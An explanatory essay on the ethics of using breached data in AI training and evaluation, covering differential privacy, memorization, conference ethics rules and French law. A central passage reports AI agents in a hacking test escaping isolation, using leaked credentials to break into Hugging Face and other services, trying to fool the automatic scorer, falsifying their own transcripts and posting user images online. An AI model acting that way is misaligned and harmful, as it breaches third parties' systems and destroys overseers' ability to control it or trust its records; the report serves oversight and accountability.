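Suppose that training without a certain sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that prints the password in that sequence. Including the sequence can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, since e² is about 7.4. The guarantee is weaker for membership inference. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a sequence was in the training data could become up to 88% sure.

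Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly, because each copy can add its own influence. With k copies of a sequence, the multiplier becomes e^(kε):

| Copies of the sequence | Multiplier at ε = 2 | Highest possible chance, starting from one in a million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | About 1 in 2,500 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | No limit |

VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and its privacy guarantee covers each repeated sequence as a separate record. Someone whose details appear in many dumps therefore has little formal protection, even though the guarantee covers each appearance. A developer could instead define a record as everything about one person, but would have to find all of it in trillions of tokens of web text.

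These are worst-case limits, and the actual risk may be much lower. Google ran the 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data and detected no memorization. It did detect some in every earlier Gemma model it tested that was trained without differential privacy. However, a test on passages of that length could miss a short password that the model had memorized.

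The protection also made the model less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size answered 40%. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Developers can limit differential privacy to fine-tuning, which takes less computation, but this doesn't protect data the model memorized before fine-tuning.

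Differential privacy does much less damage to simple statistics. The password counts that Yahoo agreed to release had an ε of 0.25, so an attacker who began 50% sure that someone was in the data could end up at most about 56% sure. *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking* (2020) argues that the Yahoo counts are better evidence than a dump, because hackers may add or omit passwords before releasing it. The counts can replace RockYou in a study of how often people choose the same password, but they cannot be used to train a guessing model because they do not include the passwords.

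### Is the model a republication of the breach?

If posting a copy of a dump is wrong, releasing a model that contains the dump might be wrong for the same reason. Cooper and Grimmelmann make the best case that a model can contain its training data. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) argues that a model has memorized a document if someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model, and that the model is then a "copy" of that material under copyright law. This holds even if nobody can find the text by looking at the parameters. A compressed file is also unreadable until a program unpacks it, but emailing a compressed password dump still distributes the passwords.

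*Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) adds that there is no way to query a model for everything it has memorized. Developers who release a model's parameters therefore cannot know exactly what they are publishing. The paper concludes that developers should train only on data they could also share, which would exclude most breached data.

The best argument on the other side is that a model does not work like a compressed file, which gives back everything put into it. A model may give back very little, and text that nobody can extract has not been published in any useful sense. Google says in a footnote to the VaultGemma paper that a model does not contain a copy of its training data, but has learned attributes of the data that sometimes let it generate the same text. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a user could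 count on extracting only 12.3% of it word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. At the lowest probability the researchers would accept as evidence of memorization in any book they studied, extraction would take more than 10²¹ attempts.

Even when extraction works, the results may be unreliable. In Zhao and colleagues' controlled tests, only about 24% of the plausible Google keys they generated were real, and about 2% of the OpenAI keys. An attacker who extracts records from a model, unlike someone who opens a dump, has to sort the real ones from the invented ones. Trying to log in can sometimes show whether a credential is real, but there is no similar check for a stolen medical record.

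Nothing in these experiments suggests that someone could recover all 14 million RockYou passwords from a language model that picked up a few copies of the list, so it is too broad to say that a model republishes a whole breach. But a model can violate privacy without holding the whole file. A copyright claim may depend on whether the model holds a substantial part of a book, whereas a single line with a name, an address and a diagnosis can ruin someone's life. If an outsider can extract that line with realistic effort, the developer has republished it, however much of the file is missing.

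The harm from memorization depends on where else the record is available. A model that repeats RockYou passwords adds almost no harm because they are already widely available. But in Kohno and colleagues' hiring scenario, a model that had memorized the stolen job applications could become the only public source once the other copies disappeared.

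## Testing dangerous capabilities on real stolen data

A developer who only tests a model on breached data, without training on it, avoids the problem of the model memorizing it. But the developer still has to hold the data and show it to the model, and the people in the data still haven't agreed to that use.

### What real data offers a tester

The best reason to use real data is that an artificial test can understate what a model can do. A test that does this has low validity, meaning that its score is a poor measure of the ability the tester cares about. For example, a company may want to know whether its model could help a blackmailer search a stolen mailbox. If the tester writes fifty tidy fake emails, the model may fail because those emails lack the nicknames and half-finished arguments that reveal secrets in real ones. The company might then release the model with safeguards that are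 too weak, which could harm people whose data is stolen in later breaches.

Developers already take risks to avoid understating their models' abilities. OpenAI (2026) says it estimates its models' maximum hacking ability by testing them without the filters that normally stop them from pursuing high-risk cyber activity.

Real data can also supply ground truth, meaning the correct answers. A leaked password is one that a real person chose, unlike the passwords of invented people in Rehman and colleagues' test of general models. But a stolen mailbox has no labels showing which emails its owner would most hate to see published. Somebody would have to read the emails to label them, which would be a further invasion of privacy.

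### Risk and recall

People whose data was stolen in a breach never agreed to the risks of testing a model on it, and most of the benefits go to others. The tester's copy could leak, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) could log in with a credential that still works. A more capable agent could do more harm with the data if something went wrong.

Real dumps can also spoil the test. A test is contaminated if its material was in the model's training data, because the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 30% of the questions and can work out half of the rest:

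score = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65

Suppose a model already knows the answers to 30% of a test and would get 50% on unfamiliar data. It scores 65%, and the tester usually can't correct for this because nobody knows how much of the test the model already knew. The model may not need to have seen the stolen data to have this advantage. Researchers have written about the most revealing messages in the Conti chats, so a model could pick them out from having read a paper about them.

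A tester could avoid contamination by choosing a breach that happened after the model's training data ends. But the victims of such a recent breach have had the least time to change their passwords, so their data is among the most dangerous to use.

### A necessity test

Before obtaining a dump of stolen data, a tester should ask whether they could answer the same question with lawful data, data used with consent, or synthetic data (invented to imitate real data), and how much less valid the results would be.

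This necessity test is stricter than Ienca and Vayena's uniqueness requirement. A tester may be unable to get a particular stolen mailbox by conventional methods, but doesn't need that mailbox to find out whether a model can search mailboxes. The Carna data and the Patreon dump would have failed the test because researchers had lawful alternatives.

A substitute only has to be good enough for the decision that depends on the result. If real data is still necessary, the same reasoning applies to how much of it the tester uses and in what form. A password study may need the passwords but not the email addresses, and a reading comprehension test never needs working credentials.

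### One question, four kinds of data

One dangerous capability to test is recognizing and prioritizing sensitive records in a data dump. Thieves can steal far more than they have time to read, and an agent that found the medical notes and love letters would save them the work. A test could give the agent 10,000 records and have it choose 100. The agent's score would be the share of its choices that are among the 100 most sensitive records, so choosing at random would score about 1%.

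| Data | What it can test | Source of the right answers | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dump | The whole task | Reviewers read people's records and rate them | Everyone in the dump |
| Real dump with its contents hashed | Whether the agent can pick out files by their headings and layout | Reviewers rate the records before hashing | Everyone in the dump, though less |
| Synthetic dump | The whole task, if the records are convincing | The tester planted the sensitive records | Nobody |
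| Volunteers' own files | The whole task, on a small scale | Volunteers rate their own files | Volunteers and the people who wrote to them |

Hashing the stolen data is a poor compromise. An agent can't recognize a diagnosis from its hash, so the test loses most of its validity, and hashing doesn't fully protect the victims. For example, there are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds and match each hash to its number. Hashing with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

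The synthetic dump is safest, and the tester can publish it. Its main weakness is that it tends to be too neat, which the tester can reduce by adding misspellings, duplicates, empty fields and thousands of dull records. Using a model trained on real dumps to write the records would be a mistake, because the model might reproduce real records.

Volunteers' files are the best source of ground truth, better even than real stolen data, because the volunteers know which of their emails would embarrass them. But they may withhold the most embarrassing ones, and their mailboxes also contain many messages from people who did not volunteer. To protect those people, the tester could ask for notes and drafts instead, or have volunteers replace their correspondents' names and remove identifying details.

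A sensible plan is to run the main test on synthetic data and check the result on a small set of volunteers' files. Suppose the developer will add safeguards if the agent scores above 50%, and it scores 80% on the synthetic data and 72% on the volunteers' files. A real dump might produce a somewhat different score but would be unlikely to change the decision. If the scores were 55% and 46%, the developer could recruit more volunteers or add the safeguards before considering a real dump.

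Low scores on synthetic data are harder to interpret. An agent that scores 5% may be bad at the task, or the fake records may contain too little useful information. The argument for using stolen data is strongest here, but testing the agent on volunteers' files can usually show which explanation is right.

### Planted secrets and real ones

Fake data sometimes gives better evidence than real data. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarizes a study by the security company Dragos of what happens to secrets that people type into AI services. Between July and November 2026, Dragos submitted about two million prompts to widely used services. The prompts contained unique web addresses and canary credentials, which are fake credentials that alert their owner when somebody tries them. Outsiders visited the addresses and used the credentials, some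 of which appeared to belong to accounts on Amazon's cloud service.

Real credentials would have made the result harder to interpret, because a working password may have leaked from somewhere else. A canary that appears in only one prompt can be traced to that prompt, but it does not show exactly how the secret got out. Dragos reported several kinds of failure, including compromised providers and unauthorized access to customers' prompts by companies that run models for others. The method also misses anyone who reads a secret without trying it, so an unused canary does not prove that the prompt stayed private.

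The Dragos study also points to a risk in testing models on real dumps. Testers who send stolen records to a model through an outside service may expose the records again. They can avoid this by running the model on their own offline computers, but only if they can obtain its parameters.

Other questions do need real data. Invented links, for example, can't be used to estimate how much sensitive information is exposed through links that security scanners and web archives make public. For *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) used software to examine about 6.1 million real links. It flagged 12,331 potential exposures, including 26 live password-reset links and 83 API keys. In samples checked by hand, up to 15% of the flagged links in each category were false alarms. The researchers notified the operators of all the link collections and 53 affected parties, several of whom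 fixed the problem.

The study as a whole passes the necessity test, but one step is doubtful. The software translated any visible non-English text with Google's online service, which presumably sent private text to another company. Running translation software on the researchers' own machines would have avoided that, though the results might have been less accurate.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

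ExploitGym tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and it does not need stolen data. The model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", an arbitrary string that proves it got in. The flag replaces the data a real attacker would steal. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused a real breach while taking this test.

The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents, starting on July 8, got out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20, informed Hugging Face, and disclosed this publicly the next day.

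The agents had used breached data to get in. One of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could make changes on the platform, and shared the credentials with other agents. An ethics board would almost certainly forbid a human researcher to try the credentials. OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

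The agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained internal credentials and rows from private datasets. They also copied some of the private data to public pages on the platform. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but that no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected. Dubach (2026) writes that the five datasets appeared to contain material related to AI tests, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorized software change that had reached users.

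Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

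The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI said in July that the models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR saw about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, so its explanation is better supported than OpenAI's early one. It also suggests an easy precaution, which is to check that every task has a solution before giving it to a persistent agent.

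An evaluator can therefore pass the necessity test on data and still create victims. When testing hacking ability, the evaluator also has to consider what the agent could reach if the isolation failed. Measuring a model's full ability may require turning off the filters that block hacking, but a monitor that only alerts staff can stay on because it doesn't lower the score. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have identified the intrusion as unsafe.

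### Warnings and a lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the intrusion. The state attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

OpenAI's own chronology gives this claim some support. In May, agents in other training runs had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents taking the hacking test, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, and the next day staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed hacking tests on July 7, but agents reached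 the internet again a day later.

OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Hindsight seems too generous an explanation for the decision to resume on July 7. The company may not have expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but it had just dealt with agents that had taken over part of its test environment, and the repairs were at most two days old.

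California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges the company refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published.

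California wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation, repayment of improperly obtained money or property, and any profits from the practices. None of these remedies is specifically about the data the agents copied.

### Telling the people affected

A company whose agents break into someone's system owes the victim a prompt and specific warning, sent to a person who can act on it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked the intrusion to its agents, but Hugging Face had already detected and contained the intrusion on its own.

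Later notices took longer. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal in June. According to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, OpenAI discovered this in August and disclosed it on September 10 in an email to a general government inbox. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that this was unacceptable. Such an email may meet a duty to notify, but if nobody reads it for a week, it does little for the people whose records are at risk.

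OpenAI sends notices as it confirms each case, starting with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that it had notified more than 100 organizations by September 26. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that about 50 petabytes of data, or 50 million gigabytes, were under review. Some delay is understandable at that scale. But these notices go to organizations, and a person whose exposed password let an agent in also needs to be told, because only that person may know where else the password works.

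Sometimes the company can't identify the people it should warn. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. In 53 cases, the agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites through unlisted links. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI got most of the images taken down. It had removed names and contact details before using them, so it could not identify or directly warn the users, according to Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026).

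Anonymization probably made the leak less harmful, but it also left the users unable to protect themselves. A company could keep a separate, locked list that links records to accounts and use it only for warnings and deletion requests. That list could also be stolen, so it makes more sense for private photographs than for harmless text. The leak also matters for tests that use breached data, because if the agents had been working on a stolen database, they could have posted parts of that instead.

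### What to do with the data and the transcripts

OpenAI's own agents took the Hugging Face data during an OpenAI test, so the company can't attribute the theft to someone else, as a researcher who downloads an existing dump can. OpenAI therefore has a stronger duty than that researcher to put things right, and a weaker claim to benefit from anything the agents obtained.

However, deleting everything at once would have been a mistake, because the preserved evidence helped the victims. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an account the agents used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and the match helped show that both companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI now has another reason to keep the evidence, since companies generally have to preserve evidence relevant to a lawsuit against them.

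But keeping such material carelessly is dangerous. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared storage area, and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal servers. The material should be stored where no agent can reach it, with a record of who opens it and a date for deleting it once the investigation and the court case are over.

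Whether anyone may study the transcripts depends on what they need to see. METR's researchers needed real transcripts to learn why agents joined the attack, but they didn't need working passwords or rows from customers' datasets. METR says OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board where the agents had been trading credentials. This material probably included some victims' data. OpenAI could have replaced each credential with a consistent label, such as "credential 7", so that a reader could still follow it from one agent to another. Leaving the transcripts intact was defensible for an urgent investigation by three people working at OpenAI's offices, but it would not be for a public release.

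Researchers who use the transcripts also need to check them, as Boustead and Herr advise for leaked data generally. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages, in which the command shown differed from the one the agent had run.

Training on the copied datasets is the easiest use to reject. The owners did not agree to it, and because the data appears to come from AI tests, a model trained on it would get inflated scores on those tests. OpenAI could unintentionally benefit from its agents' theft, so it has to search for the copied files and exclude them from later training sets.

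Training on the transcripts is harder to judge, because developers could use them to teach models not to behave this way or to build monitors that recognize an attack early. The models could memorize any credentials left in the text, and might also learn the attack methods. A developer can get most of the benefit by building a fictional company, filling it with synthetic records and canary credentials, and giving agents the same impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment. The developer could then use the real transcripts, with victims' data removed, for a final check on whether the monitor would have caught the attack.

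The agents that drove the intrusion ran on an internal research model that had already learned from the earlier failures, because OpenAI had trained it while agents had an improvised message board and unintended internet access. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and of models derived from it, and moved the copies into restricted storage. This was a sacrifice, but it was better than deleting the transcripts while continuing to use a model that had learned from those runs.

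## What research conferences require

OpenAI could decide for itself what to do with that model, but academic researchers who use breached data usually want to publish their results, so they also have to meet a conference's requirements. Much of the most important new work in computer science appears at conferences, where a program committee of other researchers reviews the submissions. The committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds even if the science is good, and over the past few years the leading security conferences have written down their requirements in more detail.

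### What researchers reported before the rules

Thomas and colleagues examined how researchers dealt with the ethics of breached data in 30 works from 2009 to 2017. Twenty-eight of the works used such data. The other two were an ethical analysis of the Carna scan and Poor and Davidson's explanation of why they did not use the Patreon dump.

For each work, Thomas and colleagues recorded which of five ethical issues the authors discussed: whom the study might affect, what harm it might do, what safeguards they used, whether it was fair, and whether it served the public interest. They also noted common justifications, such as the claim that the data was already public, and checked for an ethics section and any mention of an ethics board. They counted issues that authors raised only implicitly.

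| Among the 28 works that used breached data | Number |
|---|---:|
| Had an ethics section | 10 |
| Discussed safeguards | 11 |
| Described limits on sharing the data | 4 |
| Reported approval from an ethics board | 2 |
| Reported an exemption from board review | 2 |
| Did not mention a board | 24 |

The audit's text gives 12 ethics sections, but two are in the works that did not use the data. Both board approvals were for surveys or similar studies the researchers ran alongside their work on leaked passwords. One exemption relied on the claim that leaked databases from websites selling online attacks contained no personally identifiable information, although Thomas and colleagues think they probably contained email addresses.

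All five password papers discussed safeguards, while none of the nine works on classified or financial leaks did. But three of the password papers were among the six works, out of 28, that defended their use of the data partly by pointing out that others had used it before.

Thomas and colleagues chose works partly because they discussed ethics, so the figures for the whole field were probably worse. Researchers who leave out an ethics section may still have worked carefully, for example by encrypting their files, but readers can't tell. Thomas and colleagues therefore asked conferences and journals to require an ethics section whenever a paper uses breached data. Authors would explain how the data was obtained and protected, why they needed it, and what harm and good the study could do.

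### USENIX Security changes its rules

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces how the four leading security conferences came to have ethics rules. It draws on 99 calls for papers, in which organizers tell authors what to submit, and interviews with 20 security researchers. Interviewees recalled that informal debates about ethics began in the 2000s, partly over studies of leaked personal data. USENIX Security, one of the four conferences, put a single sentence on ethics in its call in 2013, and the other three had mentioned the subject by 2017.

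USENIX required an ethics section in every paper for its 2025 conference, which surprised many authors. According to Hantke and colleagues, the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first of its two rounds, mainly because they had no ethics section. Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, quotes the organizers' figures: 245 administrative rejections in the first round and 105 in the second, out of 2,385 submissions. These totals include papers that broke other submission rules, and an administrative rejection did not mean that anyone had judged the research unethical.

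In 2026 USENIX required authors to include an appendix of up to one page with a stakeholder analysis or a good reason for using another approach. A stakeholder is any person or organization that the research could affect. For a study of RockYou passwords, the list would include the site's former users, other websites where they have accounts, criminals who might use the results, and the researchers themselves. Authors had to describe the possible harms and what they had done to reduce them. They also had to justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it.

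In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX distinguishes tangible harms, such as losing money, from violations of rights, such as studying data that users "expect and desire to be private." Research on breached data can therefore violate users' right to privacy even if none of them suffers a tangible harm, so password researchers can't just argue that their work made nobody's account less safe. They may still go ahead, but if their ethical principles conflict, they have to explain their choice. USENIX used the same wording in 2025, but authors did not have to follow the guidelines precisely that year.

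USENIX also answers "No!" to the question "If I follow a procedure from past work, is saying that good enough?" Small differences between studies can change the conclusion, and so can what researchers have learned since the earlier work. The first groups to analyze RockYou learned a great deal about how people choose passwords, but a group that uses the list today to improve a guessing model by one percentage point produces much less benefit from the same intrusion. An ethics board's approval isn't enough either, because USENIX does not expect boards to understand security research well.

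Yet the guidelines contain no separate advice on breached data. Their examples include reporting security flaws, experimenting on live systems, deceiving participants and inventing things that could help both attackers and defenders. The advice on inventions would be useful to someone building a password-guessing model, but there is no specific advice on what to do with private messages in a dump that researchers didn't need, for example, or when to delete the file.

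*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap by counting people whose personal data appears in a dataset as direct stakeholders, like interview participants. It also warns that a study of a dataset can harm people the researchers never contact, if someone identifies them. This makes it harder to leave breach victims out of the analysis, but researchers still have to decide whether the study is worth the risk to those victims.

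For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages authors to include one. Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every paper, and the committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects papers using "established research approaches" will usually need little ethical analysis, and it wants to save the effort for new or substantial risks.

That makes sense for most papers, but it could create a loophole for password research. Training on RockYou is so well established that authors might conclude they have little to explain, which is close to the argument from precedent that USENIX rejected a year earlier. The 2027 call still refers authors to the 2026 guidelines, and a reviewer can ask for a fuller discussion, but only if they notice that something is missing.

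### Reflection and box-ticking

One program chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the mandatory ethics section. More than half of the interviewees nevertheless said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. Two junior researchers, however, mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher warned that strict enforcement could encourage such minimal compliance, much as complicated password rules led people to reuse passwords.

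Copied ethics statements are a particular danger with breached data because so many papers use the same few dumps. A group that uses RockYou can easily find an earlier statement about it to reword. That statement will look relevant even if the earlier group only counted passwords and the new one plans to release a cracking tool.

Twenty interviews cannot show how common box-ticking is, and people who agree to talk about research ethics probably care about it more than most. Hantke and colleagues still recommend a mandatory section, with a short checklist for authors to show that their work needs no further discussion. This seems better than a voluntary section, which authors who haven't noticed a problem are the most likely to leave out. The checklist could include a question about whether any of the data came from a hack, a leak or an accidental disclosure. Most authors could answer it in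 a few seconds, and their answers would alert reviewers to the papers that need a closer look.

### The other leading security conferences

The engineering association IEEE runs the Symposium on Security and Privacy, whose rules fit breached data fairly well. The symposium's 2026 call for papers covers work that analyzes data derived from human subjects, "even anonymized data." Authors should disclose whether their ethics boards approved the research or waived review, where this applies, and explain how they treated the people affected. If a paper deals with personal information, they must also discuss in detail how they reduced the harm to the people it identifies. Under these rules, many of the 24 works that never mentioned an ethics board would have had to address ethics review.

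The other two conferences are the Association for Computing Machinery's ACM CCS and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Hantke and colleagues describe USENIX as the only one of the four that requires an ethics section, but IEEE's 2026 call for papers requires one too.

| Conference | Ethics section | Who looks into ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Mandatory in 2025 and 2026, optional for 2027 | A research ethics committee |
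| IEEE Security and Privacy | Mandatory in 2026, but may consist of the word "None" | A research ethics committee |
| ACM CCS | Not mandatory, according to Hantke and colleagues | The chairs of each research area |
| NDSS | Not mandatory, according to Hantke and colleagues | A research ethics committee |

CCS does not strictly require board approval in 2026, but wants authors to consider ethics beyond what a board would demand. The other three conferences have all referred authors to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security has since marked as archived without publishing a replacement. Conferences can also borrow rules from each other. Financial Cryptography and Data Security, a smaller conference, took or adapted the guidelines in its *Ethics and Etiquette* (2025) from IEEE's.

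The ethics committees usually see only papers that a reviewer has flagged. A reviewer who has read dozens of papers based on RockYou may not think to flag another one. Decisions also vary between conferences. One interviewee told Hantke and colleagues about a paper that one of the four conferences rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted.

An even bigger limitation is that conferences review finished studies. By then the researchers have downloaded the breached data, looked through it and perhaps trained a model. A rejection may discourage the next group, but it doesn't undo the intrusion, and the researchers can still post their paper and model online. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult an ethics committee while planning their research. At least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the time, and two recalled an earlier advice service that closed because few people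 used it.

### Machine-learning conferences

Researchers who train models on breached data can also submit their work to machine-learning conferences, which have more detailed rules about datasets. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, applies its *Code of Ethics* to publicly available datasets as well as internal ones, so authors can't avoid the code by pointing out that a dump is already online.

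NeurIPS asks authors who create a dataset from real people's data to get explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. For breached data, that explanation is usually easy to give. The rule also applies only to authors who create a dataset, and most password researchers download an existing one. They do fall under a broader privacy rule that datasets should expose as little personally identifiable information as possible unless the people concerned have given informed consent.

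NeurIPS also asks authors to stop using datasets that the original creators have taken down, except to audit or critically assess them. This rule works well when researchers regret publishing a dataset, but it does little for breach victims, because the company never released the data and the thief is unlikely to withdraw it. NeurIPS could extend the rule by treating a public request from victims, like the one in Kohno and colleagues' hiring scenario, as a withdrawal. The audit exception might still allow researchers to check the hiring system for bias.

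The most restrictive rule for breached data is one that NeurIPS lists under human rights, which prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity." Taken literally, it would bar most password research. A model trained on the RockYou list, for example, builds on illegal activity because someone broke the law to get the list. The rule would also bar a spam filter trained on illegal spam, or a study that traces ransom payments to a criminal gang, and NeurIPS almost certainly did not mean to exclude those.

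A more reasonable reading depends on what the researchers did. It would exclude authors who broke into a company, paid a thief or encouraged a leak, because they took part in the crime or gave someone a reason to commit it. It would allow authors to use an old dump if they had no part in stealing or leaking it. They would still have to consider whether their work "facilitates" crime, wherever the data came from. A cracking tool that beginners can run may help criminals even if its developers trained it only on passwords from paid volunteers.

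NeurIPS doesn't define "builds upon" or "facilitates," so a reviewer who dislikes password research could cite the clause while another ignores it. The rule would be fairer and easier to apply if NeurIPS named the conduct it wants to prevent, such as committing or paying for a crime to get data.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, adapts the NeurIPS code in its *Research Ethics* but leaves out the clause on illegal activity, although it refers readers to the NeurIPS code for a fuller discussion. ICML asks authors to make a "reasonable effort" to identify risks directly associated with their work. They need not comprehensively address speculative misuse of a general-purpose method, but misuse of a password-guessing model is easy to foresee, so this exception is little help to its developer.

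ICML also expects authors who use personal information to make reasonable efforts to ensure that people are not identifiable in the research outputs. A table of password counts easily meets this standard. A trained model is also an output, so its developers should check whether it reproduces names or email addresses.

In 2026, NeurIPS added a documentation rule for datasets submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets Track. Submitters must describe each dataset in a standard file that software can read, according to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026). The file must cover matters such as the dataset's limitations, possible biases and intended use, and the organizers also want to know how the authors created it. Reviewers will see a flag on submissions that lack the required details.

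The rule could make it harder to present a repackaged dump as an ordinary dataset, because the authors would have to disclose its origin, describe it vaguely or lie about it. But the rule applies only to people who submit datasets to one part of the conference. Someone who trains a model on RockYou and submits a paper about the model does not have to supply the file.

### Open data and confidential dumps

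When USENIX made the ethics discussion mandatory in 2025, it also introduced an open-science policy and gave authors one extra page to cover both. The two requirements can conflict because other researchers need a study's data and code to check its results, but publishing breached data exposes its victims again. Thomas and colleagues report that some researchers have publicly re-released leaked datasets, including private information, so that others could use them.

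In 2026, USENIX expected authors to share their artifacts, such as datasets, code and programs, when they submitted a paper. If they did, acceptance depended on keeping the artifacts public. Authors could withhold material for reasons such as licensing or preventing harm if they explained why. But a separate page, USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, warned that authors who did not share artifacts "publicly and permanently" faced immediate rejection. An author who read only that page might conclude that USENIX would never accept a paper based on a confidential data dump.

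The 2027 USENIX call is clearer, since it lists "harm to study subjects" among the reasons for not making artifacts public. Authors can also give reviewers confidential access to artifacts they do not plan to publish. This works well for code but would work poorly for a stolen mailbox. Authors must use anonymous links without tracking, so they could not tell who had opened the files, and every reviewer who did would be another stranger reading the victims' messages. It would be better to withhold such files from reviewers too and explain why.

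Other conferences put less pressure on authors to publish a dump. IEEE strongly encourages them to share artifacts but does not require it. NeurIPS asks authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce the results, which can include data, but also to protect sensitive data with measures such as encryption.

Researchers can often make their work checkable without sharing the breached data. They can publish their code and a hash of the whole file, so that another group that already has the file can confirm it has the same version, run the code and compare the results. They should not publish a hash of each password, since others could recover many of the passwords. For some questions, releasing measurements is enough. Calleja and colleagues studied the source code of 151 malware samples and released a dataset of measurements without the code.

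If another group needs the records, the holder can share them under a written agreement. Weir and colleagues, for example, offered their password lists only to legitimate researchers who agreed to follow accepted ethical standards. Someone has to check each request, but an organization such as the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre can do this for the holder. The holder can also keep the records, run the other group's code on them, and return only the results.

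Withholding a dump achieves little if anyone can extract its contents from a model trained on it. Developers should therefore test a model for memorized records before releasing it and publish the results.

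## What the law says about reusing breached data

A regulator can fine a developer who used breached data or order it to delete a model. France has the most direct rule. Its data protection authority, CNIL, tells AI developers in *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) not to reuse a dataset whose creation was "manifestly unlawful", and gives a data leak as its example. It adds that anyone who downloads or reuses such a dataset may be guilty of concealment, a crime under Article 321-1 of the French Criminal Code.

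Under the French Criminal Code, concealment means knowingly holding or passing on something that came from a crime, or knowingly profiting from it, and carries a penalty of up to five years in prison. The advice from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, isn't binding. It explains how the CNIL reads the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's binding law on personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. A court could read the GDPR differently, but the CNIL would be the body investigating a French developer who ignored its advice.

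### Four checks on three datasets

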